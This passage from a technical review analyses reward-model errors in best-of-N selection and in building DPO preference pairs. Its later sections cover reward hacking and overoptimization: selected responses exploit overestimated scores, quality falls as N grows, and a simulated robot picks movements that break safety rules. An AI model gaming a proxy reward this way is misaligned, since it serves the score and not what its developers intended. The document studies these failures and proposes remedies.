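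The constant model gives every pair a 0.5 probability that people prefer the first response. If the two responses appear in random order, people prefer the first one half the time, so these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the model can't rank responses.

### What each pairing rule needs

Applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores in a pool doesn't change their order, so the best and worst responses stay the same, even if each prompt has a different function. Since DPO doesn't use the scores, the trained policy stays the same too.

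Rules that use the size of the scores can select different pairs when the scores are transformed, even if their order stays the same. In the pool of eight scored earlier, from A at 2.1 to H at −1.4, replacing each score r with e^r leaves (A, H) as the best-vs-worst pair. But pairing the responses nearest μ + σ and μ − σ gives (B, H) instead of (B, G), and a gap threshold of 2.2 allows 16 pairs instead of six. Halving the original scores would leave no pairs above the threshold.

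| Pairing rule | What it needs | Changes to the scores that leave the pairs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-worst, best-vs-random | Order within each prompt | Any strictly increasing function, which can differ by prompt |
| Fixed points such as μ ± 2σ | Relative spacing within each prompt | Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, which can differ by prompt |
| Rejection sampling with β | Size of the differences within each prompt | Adding a constant, which can differ by prompt |
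| One gap threshold for the whole dataset | Differences that mean the same for every prompt | Adding a constant, which can differ by prompt |
| One minimum score for the whole dataset | Scores that mean the same for every prompt | None, unless the minimum changes too |

The *LLM-jp-4* recipe uses both of the last two rules, since it filters pairs by top grade and by gap.

Quantiles put every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1, but they can't replace a minimum score, because the best response to a prompt gets a quantile near 1 even if all the responses are bad. A threshold on the quantile gap would also admit about the same number of pairs from every pool, including pools whose responses are almost equally good.

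Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to a strictly increasing function. It should rank responses reliably, but it doesn't have to predict preference probabilities accurately. They therefore replace the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. They use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

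They tested this in more than 12,000 runs, with an existing reward model standing in for the true reward. Each newly trained model picked the response it scored highest out of 500 for a prompt. The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry models, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong. This supports the argument for best-of-N selection, but the argument doesn't extend to KL-regularized reinforcement learning, where the optimal policy depends on the size of the rewards.

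Their definition of a correct order is stricter than best-of-N requires, because it includes pairs of responses to different prompts. In a further experiment, they trained reward models on such pairs and got better results than with same-prompt pairs. Training on these pairs should make scores more comparable across prompts, but that can't help pick the best of 500 responses to one prompt. The improvement was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, so it probably came from clearer contrasts in the training data.

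### How often the label is wrong

A reward model mislabels a pair when it puts the two responses in the wrong order. To estimate how often this happens, suppose that proxy score and true quality are jointly normal across the responses to a prompt, with correlation ρ. The difference in proxy score between two random responses then also has correlation ρ with the difference in true quality. The probability that the two differences have the same sign is

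accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/6 and the accuracy is 2/3, so the reward model mislabels one random pair in three. This error rate is plausible. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that Athene-RM-70B, one of the stronger reward models they tested, agreed with 66.6% of human votes. Some of the disagreement must come from people's inconsistency, so the model's correlation with true quality may be higher than 0.5.

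Best-vs-worst pairs have wider gaps than random pairs. Measure both quantities in standard deviations. A response with proxy score s has an expected true quality of ρs, and its actual quality varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). For two responses whose proxy scores differ by g, the expected difference in true quality is ρg, with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ²)). Therefore

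accuracy at gap g = Φ(ρg / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The best and worst of eight differ by 2.85 standard deviations on average. For ρ = 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1.16), or 0.88, so the label is wrong about 12% of the time. The table applies the same method to other pairs.

| Pair | Average gap (standard deviations) | Estimated label error |
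|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best of 8 | 0.57 | 41% |
| Two random responses | 1.13 | 32% |
| Best of 8 and a random other | 1.63 | 25% |
| Best and worst of 4 | 2.06 | 20% |
| Best and worst of 8 | 2.85 | 12% |
| Best and worst of 16 | 3.53 | 7% |
| Best and worst of 64 | 4.69 | 3% |

These figures are approximate because they use the average gap. Actual gaps vary from pool to pool, and narrow gaps add more errors than wide gaps remove. Allowing for this raises the error for the best and worst of eight to about 13.5%. For two random responses, the exact figure is 33.3% instead of 32%.

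A wider score gap makes the label more likely to be correct because the expected difference in true quality grows in proportion to the gap, while the uncertainty around that difference stays the same. This assumes constant uncertainty, which may not hold if the reward model is less accurate for the responses it scores highest.

### Testing a reward model for selection

Most reward-model benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Some newer benchmarks instead test whether the reward model can pick the best response from a list.

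*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on both pairs and best-of-N lists, using real user prompts from 49 kinds of task and responses from 14 language models. A reward model passes a best-of-N test only if it scores the winning response above every losing one. Starling-RM-34B, the highest-ranked dedicated reward model, scored 77.4% on pairs and 60.4% on lists when judging helpfulness. The difference may come mostly from the number of comparisons a list requires, because each list has at least two losers, and two independent comparisons at 77.4% accuracy would both be right about 60% of the time.

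Zhou and colleagues tested whether *RMB* predicts practical results by having each reward model pick the best of five responses to prompts from other benchmarks. *RMB*'s rankings of the reward models correlated positively with the quality of their picks, and its list format generally predicted that quality better than its pairs did. The older RewardBench predicted it poorly. A reward model that ranks well for one purpose may not rank well for another, since the leading models' ranks for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57.

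*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses lists of four responses with one correct answer, so random guessing scores 25%. The researchers also had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from one policy on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with its average result on these tasks. With so many reward models, chance is unlikely to explain this, although many of them were variants trained by the same team.

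The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* tests the spacing of a reward model's scores as well as their order. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. The model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the correct answers. Ties predicted best-of-16 results less well than most other parts did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tasks, but the spacing of scores couldn't have affected those results anyway, because best-of-16 uses only their order.

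The benchmark predicted results less well for reinforcement learning. Of the 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models improved the policy little because they were built on a different base model or trained on different kinds of prompts. Training on preference pairs partly resembles best-of-N sampling, because the reward model only has to rank the responses, and partly resembles reinforcement learning, because the policy then changes.

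Frick and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on preference pairs. They had nine reward models rank the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the top response with one at a randomly chosen rank and used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs. They then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting models. On an Elo-style scale based on these votes, the original model scored 1178 and the trained models scored between 1172 and 1216. This 44-point range means people would prefer the best trained model to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, but by less than the margin of error.

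Accuracy on individual pairs of responses predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Reward models that correctly ranked whole language models against each other had almost no advantage, and scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics, which makes the best one look stronger than it probably is.

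The list formats also test only the top of the ranking. Best-vs-worst pairing needs the bottom to be right too, and *T-pro 2.0* checked this by evaluating both the highest- and the lowest-scoring answers.

### Which corrections can change a selection

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one positive number fitted on held-out data. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't change a best-vs-worst pair. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied it to language models that moderate content. Every general-purpose model was overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, but the correction changed none of their decisions. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each type of question, and the chosen options also stayed the same.

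Temperature scaling does affect a gap threshold. If a reward model needed a temperature of 2.7, a pair would need a gap of 5.9 on the original scale, instead of 2.2, to reach the required preference probability of 0.9, and the pool of eight would yield no pairs. Using a separate temperature for each type of prompt would also change which prompts contribute pairs.

Correcting scores for another property of the response, most commonly its length, can change their order. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model's scores and response length. The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each character. With a typical penalty of 0.001 points per character, B would overtake A in the pool of eight if A were more than 400 characters longer. The right penalty depends on the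 scale of the scores, since multiplying them all by ten would raise the required difference to 4,000 characters with the same penalty.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves. It treats each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. A local regression estimates the average score at each length, and this average is subtracted from the score. The correction needs no new labels or training and takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. Using corrected instead of uncorrected scores to choose the best and worst of five responses for DPO raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model.

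The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers are better for some prompts, the correction removes part of what the reward model got right. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested it on RM-Bench. For one reward model, the correction raised accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the more heavily formatted response is worse, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on pairs where that response is better. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

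Shinoda and colleagues instead change the reward model's internal activations. They find the neurons most correlated with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. When the model scores a response, they replace those neurons' activations with typical values. They then train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five responses and report the following results on AlpacaEval 2.

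| Scores used to choose the pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B reward model | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| With length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| With length regression | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| With neuron correction | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |
| 70B reward model, uncorrected | 40.6% | 49.6% | 2,201 |

The length penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate and the lowest ordinary one, so its apparent benefit depends on the measure. The neuron correction improved both win rates and let the small reward model match a much larger one. But when the trained model was Gemma-2-9B, the correction slightly lowered the ordinary win rate, from 57.2% to 56.6%, although the paper describes the method as free of trade-offs.

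A correction can also work across a dataset but fail within each prompt's pool of responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the regression method with five reward models and 64 responses per prompt. When they combined the responses to all prompts, the method reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Some prompts elicit both longer answers and higher scores, and a regression on the combined data can't separate that difference from the reward model's bias. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters. One remedy would be to subtract each prompt's average score and length before fitting the regression.

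Fein and colleagues instead compare the reward model's internal activations for short and long answers, find the direction in which they differ, and remove that component before the model computes a score. This reduced the average within-prompt correlation to 0.04. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, average accuracy was 62.1% without correction, 61.2% with the regression and 62.8% with the direction removed. Nearly all of the gain from removing the direction came from one older reward model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

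Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and penalized long answers even when they were correct, so a fixed length penalty would make their rankings worse. Too strong a correction can also introduce a length bias. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which used a model's scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy's responses became 35% shorter without a length correction and 34% longer with the full one. The correction also slightly weakened the ranking, reducing the probability that a correct response outscored an incorrect one from 0.959 to 0.941.

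Reward models can also favour confident wording, which is a different problem from overconfident probabilities. Fein and colleagues found that adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because the hedged answer still ranks too low. Removing the direction associated with hedging changed the ranking, and average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* stayed at 70.1%. The same approach failed for a reward model's tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because it also made the model less likely to agree when the user was right.

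## Errors among the highest-scored responses as N grows

A reward model can be right on average and still overestimate the response it ranks first. Suppose eight responses are equally good, and the reward model's score for each one includes an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is then on average 1.42 above the true quality. With 64 responses, it is 2.34 above. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) calls this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

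When the responses differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error are independent and normal, the real share of the lead is on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 3, a quarter of the top response's lead over the average score reflects better quality. The highest-scored of 8 responses then scores 2.85 above average but is only 0.71 better in quality. The highest-scored of 64 scores 4.69 above average and is 1.17 better. The overestimate grows from 2.14 to 3.52, but quality also rises, so overestimation alone makes a larger pool less useful than its scores suggest, but not harmful. Quality falls only if the scores are more misleading at the top of the range than elsewhere.

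### How true quality rises and falls with N

To measure such a fall, Gao and colleagues needed the true quality of far more responses than people could judge, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They used each proxy to pick the best of N responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and scored the picks with the gold model.

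The gold score first rose with N and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial rise and β the decline. The researchers chose this form from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β.

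The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with log N, the gain declines slowly as N increases. If the peak were at N = 64, best-of-8 would achieve 85% of the peak gain, best-of-512 would achieve 92%, and the gain would reach zero only at about N = 890,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Their setup does not account for the gold model's own errors in predicting human preferences.

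They found no equally simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses per test prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gain each proxy reached at any N. This peak gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling √(log M) means raising M to its fourth power, for example from 600 to about 130 billion comparisons.

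For the smallest proxy, the √(log M) formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and a log M formula explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes the two. The √(log M) formula fitted significantly better with the larger proxies and error-free labels. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns as M increases.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain:

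gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the probability that a response is relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection can't raise the limit. But the theory treats every response's quality as independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalize, so the formula is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the right N for a particular reward model.

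### Why quality falls only if the top responses are worse

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reduce the question to one curve. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at score quantile u. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), so its average true quality is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

At N = 64, about half the weight (47%) lies above the 99th percentile. Suppose that 40% of responses in the lower half of the scores are correct and 70% of those between the median and the 99th percentile, but only 20% of the top 1%. The formula gives:

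| N | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the selected response is correct | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

By N = 64, selection does worse than picking one response at random. Pairwise accuracy would barely show the problem, because only 2% of random pairs include a response from the top 1%.

A second formula gives the effect of one more candidate:

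V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

The new candidate changes the selection only if it outscores all the others. The factor u^N·(1 − u) is the probability that the first N candidates fall below quantile u and the new one falls above it. In that case the selection moves past u, and its quality changes by however much Q changes there. The factor is never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has at most one peak, and a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't help. The factor is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of a ninth candidate depends mostly on the slope of Q near the 89th percentile, and that of a 65th on the slope near the 98.5th.

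Testing at one pool size can't rule out errors that appear in larger pools. If the reward model is wrong only about the 0.1% of responses it scores highest, this affects at most 0.8% of best-of-8 selections but 63% of best-of-1,000 selections.

### Which errors make the curve turn down

Gui, Shao and colleagues next ask what kind of error would make Q fall. They assume that the score is true quality plus an independent error, and that quality has an upper limit. Under these assumptions, whether Q falls depends on how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases.

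Suppose half of all responses are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. A good response scores 10 when its error is 9, and a bad one when its error is 10. The share of good responses at that score depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The table gives this share for four kinds of error.

| Distribution of the error | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
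| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if good and 2 if bad | 67% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

With normal errors, each additional unit of error lowers the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a higher score is always better evidence of quality, and quality keeps rising with N. With Laplace errors, that factor is constant, so the evidence stops improving and quality levels off. Student's t errors have such heavy tails that an error of 10 is almost as common as one of 9, so an extreme score is weak evidence of quality. In this example, the quality of the highest-scored response peaks at N = 11, then returns to the average quality of a random response as N grows.

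Those three cases assume that errors don't depend on quality, and in them selection never ends up worse than random choice. In the last row, errors are larger for bad responses, so nearly all extreme scores belong to bad responses. Selection from a large enough pool is then worse than random choice, even though every error is normally distributed.

Gui, Shao and colleagues also prove that if even a small share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normal, the quality of the selected response eventually falls back to the average as N grows, though with a smaller share this happens at a larger N.

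### Simulated failures and real ones

They simulated 162 combinations of quality distribution, error type and correlation between score and quality, each with pools of up to 512 responses. Quality clearly fell in 24 of the 54 combinations that used their main quality distribution. These were exactly the combinations with t-distributed errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.95. When the correlation was higher, the fall came at a larger N and was smaller, but it still happened. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

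In twelve more simulations, the reward model's error depended on response quality. Bad responses had the larger errors in six of these, and in four of those six, the quality of the selected response fell as N grew. The largest drop was 1.9 standard deviations, which left the selected response worse than a random choice. One of the reward models that failed still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. The simulations show that the predicted failures occur at practical pool sizes, but they don't show which kind of error real reward models make.

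Gui, Shao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. When the question was included, no reward model showed a statistically supported drop in the accuracy of its highest-scored answers as N grew. The clear failure came when the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 5.97 percentage points at N = 256.

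When the researchers kept the usual chat format but replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, the drop shrank to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The missing question therefore doesn't fully explain the original failure. The unfamiliar format may have caused much of it, so the failure is weak evidence about how the reward model behaves in normal use.

They also used public data from Frick and colleagues, with 32 responses per prompt, 13 reward models and five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scored eighth of responses was correct less often than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 points by N = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell from the start, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points compared with a single random response.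 One of these was Nemotron-340B, the largest of the four models.

Real failures at moderate N therefore seem uncommon and concentrated in code, at least for these reward models. The pools held 32 responses, so the results don't cover larger N, and they don't establish why code was different.

### Capping N

Gui, Shao and colleagues used the same data to test a simple cap on N. On one half of the prompts, they checked whether the top four of 32 responses were correct less often than average. If so, they lowered N to the value that had worked best on that half; otherwise they kept N = 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

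In the six failing combinations, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was under one point because most needed no cap. The cap gave a clear gain in nine of 130 tests, eight on code and one on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as accuracy in the top eighth at predicting where a cap would help. Given one case where the cap helped and one where it didn't, the top-eighth measure identified the right one 98.3% of the time and ranking accuracy 97.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike ranking accuracy, the top-eighth measure also indicates which values of N are at risk. Both measures need correctness labels, which are easy to get for code with tests but not for open-ended answers.

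### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N, the weighted random choice described earlier, doesn't always select a response whose score is overestimated. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune to set its temperature, β. HedgeTune uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which average true quality stops rising. The true scores could come from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every response. HedgeTune can also choose N for ordinary best-of-N.

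Best-of-Poisson sets the pool size to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exponentially tilted policy's at the same average score. Its only setting controls the average pool size, and quality still falls if that average is too large.

Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true scores in the top 5%. From about N = 50, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. Because they had built this fault into the data, a more realistic test used small proxy models trained on a gold model's labels. In that test, tuned soft selection reached the peak quality and kept it at larger N. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore its scores. On the data from Frick and colleagues,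 a version of soft selection based on score ranks gained almost exactly as much as the cap did.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much a reward model's errors can reduce the benefit of best-of-N. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards, both from 0 to 1, over responses from the base distribution. Leaving out constant factors, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

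C · log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

where C measures how much more probable the comparison policy makes its responses than the base distribution does. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because selection favours responses the reward model overestimates. The best N balances the two and leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3). Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no choice of N can improve on this in general, although a better method can reduce the shortfall to about ε. With ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, again leaving out constants.

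InferenceTimePessimism multiplies each response's base probability by (r − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ set so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, which limits the influence of one extreme score. The table applies these weights with β = 1 to the eight responses scored earlier, first with A's original score of 2.1 and then with an error that raises it to 6.1.

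| Method | Probability of selecting A at 2.1 | At 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 100% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-8 | 36% | 97% |
| Pessimistic weights | 30% | 70% |

For a fixed β, the pessimistic method's guaranteed quality doesn't fall as N grows. On GSM8K, its accuracy levelled off, while that of best-of-N rose and then fell. The pessimistic method draws N responses to calculate λ and then up to N + 1 more to select from, so it can double the number of responses needed. The developer also has to choose β.

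*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) varies the degree of caution by prompt. It uses the highest scores in the pool to estimate how thick the top tail is, then chooses a rule between greedy and pessimistic selection. This needs no labels, but a pool of eight offers very few scores for the estimate. The shape of the score distribution also can't show directly whether the top responses are good. Gui, Shao and colleagues used a different measure of the spread of top scores to predict where a cap would help, and it did worse than guessing. They did not test Best-of-Tails.

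Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unusual responses individually. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly for responses unlike its training data, and the method subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the response's score. The method needs no labels beyond those already used for the reward model, and scoring a response takes two extra forward passes, which can run in parallel. The table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

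| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks, even though the network was trained only on GSM8K. But on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model worked best. The reward model was evidently unreliable on those two benchmarks, so the results don't show how much the penalty would help with a good reward model.

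### Changing the reward model

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced overoptimization in some settings. Each added model has to score every response, and the benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single model's, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it only falls to 63%.

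*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) instead fine-tunes a single reward model. Each step takes the response the model scores highest among several samples and lowers its score relative to that of a reference response. A second loss term keeps the model consistent with the original human preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, fine-tuning raised the win rate of best-of-N selections against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Selection afterwards takes no more computation than ordinary best-of-N, but the fine-tuning requires repeated sampling.

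### A robot with an imperfect simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored each for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to this simulator by either blurring object positions or making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly. An accurate simulator then determined what actually happened.

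Across all 60 tasks, the flawed simulators still helped slightly. Raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But results on some tasks got much worse. With blurred positions, the robot handed over a soda successfully in 50% of attempts at N = 5 but only 10% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such tasks because they showed the effect, and each single-task percentage comes from just ten attempts.

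More generally, a larger N can result in more selected movements that break a safety rule even though the simulator predicted they were safe. In one fixed set of decisions with blurred positions, a selection rule that considered only movements predicted to be safe chose 95 of these violations at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. No filter that relies on the same simulator can remove them.

The prediction that selection keeps improving as N grows requires normally distributed errors in the score itself. Here the position errors were normal, but they passed through a simulation with contacts and thresholds, which can turn a small position error into a large scoring error, so the result need not contradict the prediction.

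Soft selection raised safe completion by about four points when the arm's response was wrong, but by only 1.3 points when positions were blurred. Reweighting progress and safety helped on some tasks but made results worse under one type of error.

### What this means for preference pairs

These experiments all test the selection of an answer or a movement, and none trains a policy on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The closest of the pair experiments described earlier is by Xiao and colleagues. Training on best-vs-worst pairs gave worse results at large N, but the experiment did not separate reward model errors from other causes.

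The identity for V(N) does extend to pairs, although this is an inference and not a published result. The worst of N has density N·(1 − u)^(N−1), so the average difference in true quality between the chosen and rejected responses is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·(u^(N−1) − (1 − u)^(N−1)) du

Errors at the bottom of the ranking matter as much as errors at the top. For example, a reward model might give its lowest scores to correct answers in an unusual format, and best-vs-worst pairing would teach the policy to avoid them. For the earlier example, where 40% of the lower half and 70% of the upper half are correct, the table shows the probability that the chosen response is correct minus the probability that the rejected one is.

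| Faults in the ranking | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only 20% of the top 1% are correct | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Also, 90% of the bottom 1% are correct | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.17 |

With both faults, the chosen response at N = 64 is on average worse than the rejected one. At N = 8, the pairs keep about three quarters of their value, because few pools contain a response from either extreme.

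The four kinds of error also affect pairs differently. When errors are normally distributed, as the earlier estimates of label error assumed, larger pools give more accurate labels. When errors have heavy tails in both directions, the chosen and rejected responses both approach average quality as the pool grows, so the labels become close to random. When bad responses have the largest errors, they fill both ends of the ranking in a large pool, so most pairs contain two bad responses.

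Some remedies need changes before they suit preference pairs. A cap on N limits errors in both the chosen and rejected responses, and a developer can also apply it to only one of them, as Xiao and colleagues did by always taking the rejected response from five samples. But subtracting a penalty for unusual responses helps only with the chosen response. It also makes an unusual response more likely to be picked as the rejected one, even if the reward model has misjudged it. To be cautious about both, a developer would subtract the penalty when picking the chosen response and add it when picking the rejected one. An ensemble could use its lowest score for each candidate when picking the chosen response and its highest when picking the rejected one. The method of Xu and colleagues lowers the scores of overestimated responses, but it isn't designed to correct those that the reward model underestimates.
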